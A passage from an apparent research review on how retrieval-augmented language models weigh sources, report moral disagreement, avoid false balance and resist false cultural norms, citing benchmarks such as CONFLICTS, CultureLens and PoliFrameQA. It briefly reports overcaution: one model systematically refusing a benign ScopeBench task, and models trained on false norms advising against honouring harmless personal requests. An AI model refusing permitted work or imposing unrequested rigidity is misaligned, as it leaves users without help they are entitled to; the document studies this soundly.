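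Loi found a similar effect when models rated the strength of policy arguments. GPT-6 Sol scored a national-security argument 0.359 when Loi attributed it to the peace group CODEPINK and 0.639 when he attributed it to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument received nearly the same score with either attribution, so the model did not mark down everything from CODEPINK. Wang and Koch (2026) also found, in *Beyond Sycophancy*, that views on moral dilemmas had more influence when the prompt presented them as the model's own earlier answers.

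Loi recommends separating three questions that the models' explanations conflated: whether this source would plausibly make this argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. He does not conclude that models should ignore sources. A surprising attribution might be a reason to doubt that CODEPINK wrote the argument, but it doesn't weaken the reasoning.

### The debate about moral testimony

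Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should accept a moral claim on another person's word. Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she takes a trustworthy friend's word that it is.

Hills allows that Eleanor might gain moral knowledge this way, but she would still lack moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. If Eleanor can't say what is wrong with eating meat, she will struggle to decide about fish or leather. Hills argues that people need this understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. They should therefore use moral advice to help them think rather than simply defer to it.

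Paulina Sliwa replies in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) that moral testimony is no more problematic than other testimony. People often rely on moral advice, and doing so can be responsible when their own judgment is likely to be biased. Suppose a woman has to divide her late mother's belongings between herself and her brothers. If she knows she tends to favour herself, she has good reason to trust an impartial friend's view of what is fair. David Enoch argues from risk in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). If deferring to the friend makes her less likely to wrong her brothers, then insisting on her own judgment puts them at risk for the sake of her moral independence.

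I find no need to choose between these positions to reject automatic deference to a web page.

Sliwa's argument is most persuasive when the adviser is impartial and knows the situation. A columnist whose article the search engine happened to return knows nothing about the family at the birthday party, and the user didn't choose to ask that columnist. If the model adopts the columnist's verdict without giving the reasons, the user also faces the problem Hills describes.

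Choosing a moral adviser by track record is difficult too. Sarah McGrath points out in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008) that we have no independent check on moral expertise comparable to checking a forecast against the actual weather. A developer could not write "right in 7 of 8 earlier moral judgments" in a header without first deciding which judgments were right.

### What the prompt can ask for

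For a reported norm, the source should be able to change the model's answer. The header can give the organisation that collected the data, the date, the population and the sample size. The prompt can include instructions to prefer recent, well-sampled evidence about the relevant group, to count copies of one report as a single source, and to name the group in the answer.

For a contested question, the header can give the writer's expertise and interests. If the father who defends reading a teenager's messages sells monitoring software, the user should know. If he is a psychologist, his expertise supports his claims about how teenagers react to being monitored, but it doesn't establish that parents have a right to monitor them. A developer can prompt the model to attribute the conclusion to the writer, check the factual premises against suitable sources, and assess the reasoning separately.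 *ConflictRAG* (2026) similarly separates factual conflicts, where it ranks sources by qualities such as authority and recency, from conflicts of opinion, where it presents every viewpoint with its source.

When a moral norm is firmly established, a text's source should affect only how much the model trusts the text as a description of facts. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 are authoritative evidence of how Nazi Germany defined citizenship, but they are not evidence that Jews deserved fewer rights. A model that ranks government sources first needs an explicit instruction that official status lends no support to a demeaning claim.

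Su and colleagues' label exchange could test all three instructions. Changing a survey's label from high to low should make the model rely less on its finding. Changing the label on the father's essay should not affect how the model assesses his reasoning, and changing the label on the hateful page should not make the model more likely to agree with it.

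## The view that the model should report the disagreement

Checking a source can't show whether the father who defends reading a teenager's messages is right. On the third view, the model should report that parents disagree about the question and not try to settle it. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar system, which detects conflicts between documents and leaves a person to resolve them.

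Reporting the disagreement suits contested questions because a model can accurately describe who thinks what even when people disagree on the answer. The model avoids credulity because it doesn't adopt the father's view, and it avoids rigidity as long as it describes his view in terms he would accept. The hard part is deciding which disagreements to report and how much room to give each side.

### More evidence, same disagreement

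Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument for this view in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They examined 36 datasets for evaluating RAG and found only one that tests how well a system summarises opinions. Nearly all the others assume that a question has a right answer and treat documents that contradict it as noise.

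They compare a question about the US corporate tax rate with one about what small business owners think of current tax policy. Let D be the documents available to the system and θ the thing the question asks about. For the tax rate, more documents narrow the probabilities to the single true value, θ*:

P(θ | D) → δ(θ − θ*)

The symbol δ means that all the probability sits on one point. For the owners' opinions, more documents lead to the spread of views in the population:

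P(θ | D) → P_pop(θ)

If 60% of owners dislike the policy and 40% like it, interviewing another thousand will make those figures more precise, but it won't turn them into 100% and 0%. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the figures epistemic, because it comes from ignorance and shrinks with evidence. The uncertainty that remains is aleatoric, and here it comes from real differences between people.

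The two cases call for different objectives. Write H for entropy (uncertainty), Y for the answer, q for the question and R(q) for the retrieved documents. Ordinary retrieval tries to maximise:

information gain = H(Y | q) − H(Y | q, R(q))

In words, the best documents are those that leave the model least uncertain. For opinions, Agrawal and colleagues would instead minimise:

loss = W₂(P_pop, P_model) − λ × H(P_model)

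W₂ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much moves and how far. If the model's answer suggests that 80% of owners dislike the policy, a fifth of the probability has to move to the other side. The second term rewards the model for keeping its answer spread out, to discourage false consensus, and λ sets the size of the reward. A large λ would spread the answer too widely, and with two opposing positions it could favour an even split when nine people in ten agree.

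Agrawal and colleagues can't yet optimise this loss directly, so they tested a simpler method. Before any search, a language model splits each document by topic and records the writer's sentiment, its strength and some details about the writer. On posts from a forum for online sellers, this brought the sentiment of the retrieved documents 18% closer to that of the whole collection. On reviews of three hotels, the improvement was 24% to 48%. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum posts and preferred the new system's answer in 79.2% of pairs.

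Some of this gain came from finding more posts that were on topic. Ordinary search often returned off-topic posts, and the new system raised the share that mentioned the topic from 24.8% to 35.4%. With one of the models that prepared the documents, splitting them by topic without the opinion labels produced a wider range of sentiment than the full system did.

The formal argument is strongest for reported norms. The correct answer to "What do parents think about posting pictures of other people's children?" is a range of views, so a model that gives only one view has made a factual error. "Is it wrong to post them?" is a contested question, and answering it with the range of views requires a further premise that doesn't follow from the mathematics, such as that an assistant with millions of users shouldn't take sides where informed people disagree. Many people would accept that premise.

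### Naming the type of conflict first

A model that reported every disagreement would be tiresome and often misleading, since many disagreements have a simple cause, such as an outdated web page. Cattan and colleagues therefore sorted the 458 questions in their benchmark, CONFLICTS, into five types by how the retrieved documents relate to one another, and specified how a model should respond to each type.

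| Type | Questions | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source |

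Annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the documents. A person can accept that buses are faster than cars in one city and slower in another, but not that humans are both fundamentally good and fundamentally evil. The conflicting-opinions type also includes medical disputes and a question about the origin of the hot dog, so its results are only partly about values.

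The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in "thinking" mode, behaved as specified. Cattan and colleagues combined the last two types because both require choosing the correct answer.

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Prompt supplies the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
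| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

When opinions conflicted, the unsuccessful answers gave a single viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. The improvement from 36.2% to 87.9% suggests that the model could already write a fair summary and that it had failed mostly because it didn't detect when one was needed. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgments on 89 of 100 sampled answers.

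Recognising the type is harder than acting on it. Cattan and colleagues asked five models only to name the type, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time.

Newer models still often state one side of a dispute as fact. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 contested questions with documents on both sides. They split each answer into claims and counted those that at least one document supported and at least one contradicted. With an ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of claims fell into this group. Two prompts that asked for balance changed each model's figure by less than two percentage points, and one of them made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

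The figure of half the claims sounds worse than it is, because only 14% to 19% of the documents that bore on an average claim contradicted it. The score also depends on wording. "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a document about severe allergies, but "most people should get vaccinated, with some medical exceptions" doesn't, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. An answer that sets out both sides fairly but doesn't attribute the arguments could therefore still score badly.

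Training may help more than prompting. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models to write out their reasoning before answering. The model first notes whether each document supports an answer, then names one of Cattan and colleagues' five types, and then either answers with citations or declines to answer. The training and validation set had 943 examples, 158 of which involved conflicting opinions.

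The clearest improvement was in deciding whether to answer. Mishra and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both needless refusals and missed ones. Untrained models scored at most 0.43, and trained ones at least 0.83. With a 40-word prompt, the share of claims that a suitable document supported rose from at most 0.11 to between 0.86 and 0.88, although a claim counted only if the answer also cited the document. Training on the final answers alone did worse on every measure with that prompt, so writing out the judgment seems to matter. These gains mainly show that the trained models are better at recognising when the evidence is too thin, which is a different skill from describing a moral opponent fairly.

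### When the documents lean one way

A model can report only the disagreement it finds. If a search returns five essays by parents who read their children's messages, an accurate summary of them will still mislead the user about the debate.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 210 controversial questions across 42 topics by adding documents that were factually grounded but argued for only one side. Two reviewers examined 252 of the 588 documents and, after discussion, judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims with real sources.

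To measure the effect, a separate model classified each answer as for, neutral or against. The stance score is the average over *n* answers:

s = (1/n) × Σ v, where v is +1 for, 0 neutral and −1 against

If 50 of 100 answers are for, 20 are neutral and 30 are against, the score is +0.2. The score excludes refusals, because counting them as neutral would make a model that stopped answering look balanced.

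Without the added documents, the main model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored +0.043. The score moved steadily as the share of one-sided documents rose. When these averaged 18.9% of the documents on each topic, it reached +0.373 with extra documents in favour and −0.325 with extra documents against. Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta, shifted in the same directions, to between +0.318 and +0.495 and between −0.095 and −0.424 respectively. Checking documents one at a time won't catch this form of credulity, because each document may deserve some trust and the fault lies in the selection.

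Yang and colleagues' remedy is to balance the documents the model receives. A small classifier labels the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral, and the program gives the model two for, two against and one neutral. If it can't fill a place from those 20, it looks as far down as the fiftieth result. They also add an instruction saying that the documents may be unbalanced and that the model should weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. The table gives Claude's stance scores at the 18.9% level.

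| | Extra documents in favour | Extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced selection only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Document selection accounted for most of the effect, as one might expect, since an instruction can't supply arguments that the documents lack. Choosing documents for variety of content was less reliable than balanced selection, because two essays can share no arguments and still reach the same verdict. When the extra documents opposed the claim, choosing for variety included fewer of them than balanced selection did (0.90 per question versus 0.99), yet the answers leaned further, at −0.148.

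The stance score describes a whole set of answers, so a system that argued strongly in favor on 105 questions and strongly against on the other 105 would score a perfect zero. A test without the added documents, in which GPT-5.4 graded answers on a five-point scale, gives better evidence about individual answers. In that test, the full remedy raised the score for covering the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 and left the scores for accuracy and support from sources almost unchanged. The classifier remains a weak point because it mislabeled at least one of the five selected documents for 23% to 30% of the questions. Most of its errors confused documents in favor with documents against.

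### Balanced sources, slanted facts

Even a balanced set of documents can produce a slanted answer, because the model still has to choose what to repeat. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, studied this choice with PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions about US political news. Each question comes with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same issue. The centre article is centrist only relative to the other two and may not be neutral.

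For each article, a model wrote an answer using that article alone. Lai and colleagues broke these answers into about 71,400 short factual statements. They labelled about 5,200 as slanted, meaning that only one side's account included the fact and that including it could sway a reader, even if the fact was true. One question was how Dan Bishop's ties to Donald Trump affected his win in a North Carolina special election. With all three articles in the prompt, the answer focused on Trump's rally and how it energised Republicans.

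Models passed on much of this slant. Llama 2 7B reproduced 55% of the slanted facts from the left, 57% from the centre and 60% from the right. All four models in the main comparison repeated right-leaning slanted facts more often than centre ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. The evidence that models inherit slant is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they favour a side. The side whose slanted facts were repeated most often also changed between generations of models. Newer and larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, were not consistently better. The labels are also uncertain because the automatic detector agreed only moderately with human annotators.

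Lai and colleagues then tried four ways to reduce the slant. Two were prompts, one asking for neutrality and the other also defining left, centre and right reporting. The other two were preference training with DPO and with RLHF. All four reduced the share of slanted facts in the answer but also made it less informative. The most extreme case was DPO on Qwen2-7B, which mostly taught the model to say less. The slanted share of its facts fell from 10.0% to 2.4%, while its coverage of the shared and neutral facts fell from 54.0% to 20.6%.

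The DPO models also reproduced a slightly larger share of each side's slanted facts, even though their answers were briefer and such facts had become rarer in them. This is hard to explain, so the per-side figures for the debiasing methods deserve some caution.

Omitting facts is a poor way to be neutral when a user has asked about a dispute. An answer could keep the slanted fact and say which source emphasised it. For example, it could say that the right-leaning report focused on the rally, while the centre one focused on earlier allegations of ballot fraud. The user could then see the framing and allow for it. This approach would probably earn little credit under PoliFrameQA's measures, because they count a slanted fact as reproduced however the answer presents it.

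### Training towards a mix of perspectives

To report a disagreement, a model has to be able to state both sides. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports that one-sided value training can weaken that ability. Its proposed alternative, stance-distribution matching, uses no retrieved text and trains a model towards a mix of perspectives that the developer sets in advance.

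Ordinary RLHF maximises reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty:

objective = average reward − (1/β) × KL(model, original model) − (1/η) × KL(p, q)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Here p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and q is the developer's target. A larger β allows more drift from the original model, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly.

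They prove that the best solution changes only how often each perspective appears. Among the answers that express a given perspective, the model keeps the preferences that ordinary reward training would have produced. With two perspectives, the result is a compromise between two sets of odds:

odds = (odds under ordinary training)^(1−α) × (target odds)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

Suppose ordinary training would make a model favour one perspective 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, and the target is an even split. With α = 0.5, the odds fall to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, so the favoured perspective appears 81% of the time. With α = 0.9, it appears 57% of the time.

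That result applies to each question separately, but estimating the mix for every question would take many sampled answers. In practice, a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 7 on a scale between two opposing cultural values, and training compares the pooled ratings for all relevant questions with the target.

In preliminary tests, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was rewarded for one value and given a target mix for another. Divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for attitudes to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism against collectivism. The model still chose the rewarded values more often, with one rising from 43% to 97% of choices and the other from 82% to 91%.

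Pooling means that each answer can be completely one-sided. On a scale from strong to weak concern for children's privacy, a model could achieve an even mix by telling every user that posting the birthday pictures is wrong and that reading a teenager's messages is fine. Even if it gave different users different answers about the pictures, a parent who asked once would get one view and no sign that others exist.

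The targets in these tests also gave no weight to the midpoint of the scale, where a judge would probably place an answer that presents both sides. In the individualism run, the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%, which counted as progress. Stance-distribution matching addresses the real problem that millions of people may hear the same opinion from the same model, but it can make individual answers worse at showing disagreement. A developer could move the target towards the midpoint, but a judge might also place bland answers that take no position there.

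### False balance

The usual objection to reporting disagreement is that it produces false balance, presenting a weak or discredited position as though it had the same standing as a well-supported one. An answer that gives equal space to the claims that vaccines do and don't cause autism leaves the user worse informed than an answer that simply says they don't.

Agrawal and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that their approach might amplify fringe or harmful views, and reply that they want each view to appear in proportion to how common it is. Yang and colleagues' quota gives both sides equal space regardless of how many people hold each view. Which rule is better depends on the question. If 80% of parents expect to be asked before someone posts a picture of their child, a user who asks what parents expect needs that figure, and two documents on each side would wrongly suggest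 that parents are evenly split. A user who asks whether posting is *wrong* is better served by the strongest arguments on each side, because the number of people who hold a view isn't an argument for it.

Neither rule handles the hateful page well. Under the proportional rule, the claim that children of a certain ethnic group deserve less privacy would get 40% of the space if 40% of the documents made it. Agrawal and colleagues add a fairness term, but it protects the representation of the groups who write the documents, so it would not protect the children the page is about. The quota could be worse. If the top 20 results contained no documents in favour of the claim, the program would search the next 30 for some. Yang and colleagues meant the quota only for questions with real arguments on both sides, so a system that used it would first have to identify those questions.

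Defenders of reporting generally answer that the model should first judge the type of conflict and present a debate only where there is one. The CONFLICTS results allow a rough test of this reply. The best model named the type correctly for 65.3% of the questions, well above the 35% it would get by always choosing "no conflict", but it was still wrong on more than a third of them.

On this benchmark, naming the type first improved Gemini's answers more than that figure suggests. Its success rate rose by 37.1 percentage points, or about 43 questions, on conflicting opinions and fell by 3.7 points, or about six questions, where there was no conflict. Failures on the no-conflict questions frequently involved hedging or offering several possible answers, which is a mild form of false balance.

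Cattan and colleagues chose their questions to include plenty of conflicts, but ordinary searches may contain far fewer. At these rates, the losses on settled questions would cancel the gains on contested ones once settled questions were about ten times as common. A search engine that mostly handles questions about opening hours and release dates could easily exceed that ratio. It might do better to name the type only when the question looks contestable.

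Supplying the correct type raised success by about another 15 points on both kinds of question, so better classification would help. Classification could also improve a good deal before its accuracy was limited by how often human reviewers agree. Mishra and colleagues' reviewers agreed on the type for about 95% of the benchmark questions and 83% of the training questions.

But even a perfect classifier would mishandle the hateful page, because none of the five types suits it. Nobody could reasonably agree with both that page and one defending equal privacy, so by the annotators' test the two are conflicting opinions. The specified behaviour for those is a neutral summary. "Misinformation" doesn't fit either, since the page could make its moral claim without getting any facts wrong. Cattan and colleagues used only safe questions and left harmful and hateful content for later work. A developer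 would have to add a sixth type for firm norms, where the model would state the norm plainly and, if a user asked, describe the page accurately without presenting it as one side of a debate.

Someone then has to decide which questions belong in the sixth type, and the answer can vary by place. Sweden banned the smacking of children in 1979, while parents in many other countries still argue about it. A survey can show whether people disagree, but not whether their disagreement is informed or whether one side deserves consideration.

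*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assigns each document to a separate copy of a language model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The other copies can then revise their answers over several rounds. The system does not give the whole question a single label. When asked when Michael Jordan was born, for example, it keeps 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, and drops a false date of 1998.

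Having a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B read each document outperformed other retrieval methods by up to 11.4 percentage points on ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 on questions with misleading documents. With this setup, a view that appears in only one document is less likely to get lost among many documents that repeat another view.

Although the tests were all factual, the design could in principle do what the five types can't, by keeping two opposing columns about the birthday pictures and dropping the hateful page. The aggregator rejects 1998 because better evidence contradicts the date, but to reject the hateful page's moral claim, it would probably have to rely on the default it learned in training. That default could also lead it to drop a column that it ought to report.

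## Do models check a stated norm before they adopt it?

A model that follows whatever a search returns is safe only if something filters out false norms first. On the open web, the model has to do the filtering itself, and the weighing view assumes it can.

Researchers can test whether a model checks a reported norm by looking up the real custom, putting a false version in the prompt and seeing which one the model uses.

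### True and false customs in 75 countries

*The Culture Within* ran this test on a large scale with a benchmark called CultureLens, which has 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online collection of country profiles, and wrote a scenario around each one. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the atlas, people there don't open gifts immediately, so the right answer is to set the present aside. DeepSeek also wrote an opposite norm for every scenario, which in this case was "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving."

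Three open-weight models then gave advice in their own words, with different information in the prompt each time. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the atlas, and human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time. The table gives the share of answers that matched.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
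| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

The models used true norms very well, as in the experiments on normative RAG, but they did worse with a false norm than with no information. When they only had to choose between two written answers, they picked the right one 36.0%, 29.1% and 44.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

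Naming the country made Llama and Gemma less likely to give the right advice when they were given a false norm, even though it told them which customs to compare the norm with. Llama's rate of right advice fell from 28.4% to 17.9% and Gemma's from 25.7% to 17.1%, while Qwen's hardly changed. Naming the country seems to make any norm, true or false, more believable. Given a true description of how Saudis beckon someone, Qwen called the gesture incorrect or even rude when the prompt didn't mention Saudi Arabia, and "absolutely correct" when it did.

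These three models are fairly small, but larger ones also accept false claims about norms, even when the user asks them to check. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 21 frontier models statements that misdescribed who a norm applies to, such as by presenting a local custom as binding on everyone, and asked whether each statement was accurate. One model systematically refused the task. The others accepted the error, or corrected it with another error, in 29% to 51% of cases. Six models could sort norms into universal and local ones with at least 97% accuracy but still failed on 40% to 42% of the statements.

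That rate may be somewhat too high. Some of the statements assigned a custom to the wrong country in the same region, and neighbouring countries often share customs. Liang and colleagues describe the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, but people in Japan observe it too.

### The right answer was still available

A model might follow a false norm because it never learned the real one. To rule this out, CultureLens left the false norm in the prompt but stopped the answer from drawing on it through attention, the mechanism in each layer that lets later tokens use information from earlier ones.

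Blocking the norm in every layer raised Llama's share of right answers on a sample of 400 scenarios from 18.0% to 58.0%, almost the same as the 58.8% it scored with no norm stated. Gemma's share rose from 14.2% to 66.5%, compared with 68.0% with no norm. Most of this effect came from a narrow band of middle layers. Blocking the norm in four of Llama's 32 layers produced 73% of the improvement, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 produced 86%.

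The researchers then separated the scenarios that a model could answer correctly from the country's name alone. On these, a false norm had cut Llama's score to 25.5% and Gemma's to 17.6%, and blocking the norm raised those scores to 88.9% and 85.7%. Blocking helped much less on the remaining scenarios, where scores were only 13.9% and 25.8%. So the false norm had overridden knowledge that the models still had. Qwen's design doesn't allow this kind of blocking, but erasing the norm from its internal state before the middle layers had the same effect, raising its score on the scenarios it could answer from the country's name from 53.3% to 93.4%.

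True norms take the same route through the models as false ones. When the researchers erased norms at one layer after another, the effects of both faded at nearly the same depth in all three models. This experiment showed no sign of a separate step in which the models test a norm before using it.

There is some sign of a check, though. From the middle layers onward, a model's internal state differs depending on whether the stated norm fits the country. This difference predicted which false norms a model would resist with an AUC of 0.575 for Llama and Gemma and 0.731 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen norm the model resisted gets a higher value than a randomly chosen one it adopted, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen also resisted most often, so it may do some checking.

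This suggests that context-aware decoding would do poorly here and that methods that can push a model back towards its memory may do better, since the memory is still there. But nobody appears to have tested either kind of method on CultureLens.

### What makes a norm convincing

How the prompt introduced a norm affected the models' answers far more than whether the norm was true. The researchers kept each false norm the same and changed only the wording around it. Qwen answered correctly 48.0% of the time when the prompt stated the norm plainly, 91.0% when the user added "I am not sure this is right", and 5.0% when the prompt attributed the norm to "a guide to local customs". Llama and Gemma followed the same pattern. Llama scored 43.2% with the user's doubt and 6.5% with the guide, while Gemma scored 59.5% and 7.5%.

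The guide is the closest of these to retrieval, because a retrieved document usually comes with a title and a publisher. Qwen's better score in the main table is therefore little reason to trust it in a search system.

However, the plain version probably exaggerates the problem. "This interaction takes place in Indonesia. Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" can be read as a false claim about Indonesia or as a description of this particular party. In a sample of 15 answers in which Qwen followed a false norm, 12 attributed the norm to the prompt. One answer, about authority in an Egyptian household, described the usual custom correctly and then added that "your prompt explicitly overrides this general cultural norm". That is a fair way to read an instruction, but Llama's mistakes are harder to justify. It had correctly advised that a guest in Sweden may politely decline a second helping,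 but after reading a false norm it wrote that declining is impolite *in Sweden*.

### Arguments on contested questions

A model cannot look up the answer to a contested question in a reference work. If it changes its answer after reading a good essay, it may be responding as a thoughtful person would. It would be more worrying if the model changed its answer regardless of the reasons it was given.

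Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political issues, such as gun control and access to abortion. The models then read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, with no instruction to agree with it, and answered again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%, and the shifts were generally toward the text's politics. The models changed fewer answers when they did their own research online, ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries, not whole books.

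The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a political position. GPT-5's choices in these tasks changed 9.9% of the time after the same research, so its 1.7% is somewhat less reassuring than it looks.

Direct argument had a larger effect. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its answers. It changed 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. GPT-OSS-120B changed 24.4% in both cases. The researchers had picked safety questions that one model was willing to help with and the other refused, which left a lot of room for answers to change.

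To find out what in the reading had caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. If the models were responding to arguments about gun control, for example, hiding the sentences about gun control should have weakened the effect. On ten questions chosen for this test, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after conservative texts, whether the researchers hid 10 sentences or 200. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed far fewer, with no consistent pattern. This suggests that the specific arguments didn't cause most of Grok's shift. It doesn't prove that Grok ignored the reasoning, because a book's general outlook can legitimately bear on a question it never mentions.

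Models can switch sides on a political question when only its vocabulary changes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same political questions in the terms that opposing sides use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Neither version contained any argument, though the wording was in the user's question rather than in a retrieved text.

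Models don't always move toward the argument they are given. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, had GPT-4 write an argument for and an argument against each of 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Four models rated every statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with and without an argument in the prompt. Mistral's average rating went from −0.28 to 0.79 with supporting arguments and to −0.58 with opposing ones. The other three models followed the arguments less consistently. DeepSeek-R1 moved from 0.39 to −0.53 with opposing arguments but barely moved with supporting ones, and Llama 3.2 became more favourable after reading either.

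Some of the statements on which models did not change position concern firm norms, or close to it. Models kept their position on "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races" and on whether anyone can feel naturally homosexual, but changed it easily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. A developer would want roughly this division, and Kaur credits safety training for at least some of the firmness. But the division is odd in places. Models were just as firm on whether the most important thing for children to learn is to accept discipline, which parents have long disagreed about. They changed position on whether a civilised society must always have people above to be obeyed and people below to be commanded.

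Kaur's prompt told the models to answer no matter how controversial the topic was, and asked for the "correct opinion". Both instructions discourage explaining the disagreement, which many people would think is the best answer. The results are therefore better evidence of which positions a model holds firmly than of how it would treat an essay in ordinary use.

### Training models to reject false norms

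Training is more promising for reported norms, because the trainer knows which answers to reward. The CultureLens researchers fine-tuned each model in two ways. The first used prompts that named only the country, paired with good answers. The second added prompts with true norms, false norms and statements of local values. When the norm was false, the target answer corrected it before giving advice. The table gives results for new scenarios from the 67 countries in the training data.

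| Model and training | Country only | True norm | False norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 58.6% | 93.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama, country only | 70.4% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama, with false norms | 70.1% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, none | 63.9% | 93.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma, country only | 73.9% | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, with false norms | 71.5% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, none | 73.7% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen, country only | 78.2% | 100.0% | 15.3% |
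| Qwen, with false norms | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

Teaching the models more about each country made them more likely to accept false norms. Adding false norms to the training data fixed this, and it also worked for eight countries the researchers had left out of that data, including Indonesia. On those countries, the models scored 85.9%, 87.8% and 93.4% when given false norms.

The paper's abstract reports "a small cost under a true norm". The loss was 6.4 percentage points for Llama, 5.0 for Gemma and 5.2 for Qwen on the countries in the table, and 6.0, 6.9 and 6.5 on the unseen countries. When given a true norm, the models erred about twice as often.

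Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many false norms a system meets. Suppose every norm it retrieves is either true or false by the atlas, and a fraction *f* are false. For Llama, the training gains 68.1 points on the false ones and loses 6.4 on the rest, so it pays when:

68.1 × f > 6.4 × (1 − f)

This holds once *f* is above 8.6%. The same calculation gives thresholds of 6.6% for Gemma and 9.2% for Qwen. A careful collection of local customs should fall below these thresholds, but the open web may well not. These figures come from plainly stated norms. The researchers don't report how the trained models respond when the prompt attributes a false norm to a guide, the case in which the untrained models did worst.

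As a side effect, training on false norms made the models less likely to recommend following personal requests that departed from custom. In another test, someone in the scenario made such a request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on, and the considerate response was to comply. Untrained Llama recommended complying 74.9% of the time, and the version trained on false norms only 25.6%. Gemma fell from 83.7% to 36.0% and Qwen from 84.1% to 21.0%. The models had learned to resist departures from custom in general, even those that made no claim about the country.

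Adding examples of genuine requests to Llama's training raised its score on such requests to 100%. Its resistance to false norms fell by about three points when the prompt named the country and by 14 points when it didn't. So a developer can correct this kind of rigidity if they anticipate it and write training examples for it.

### What the trained models learned

The researchers conclude that training taught the models a way of handling stated norms rather than facts about particular countries. Their measurements inside the models support this. The AUC for distinguishing false norms from true ones rose from 0.69 to 0.95 in Llama, from 0.67 to 0.94 in Gemma and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Qwen.

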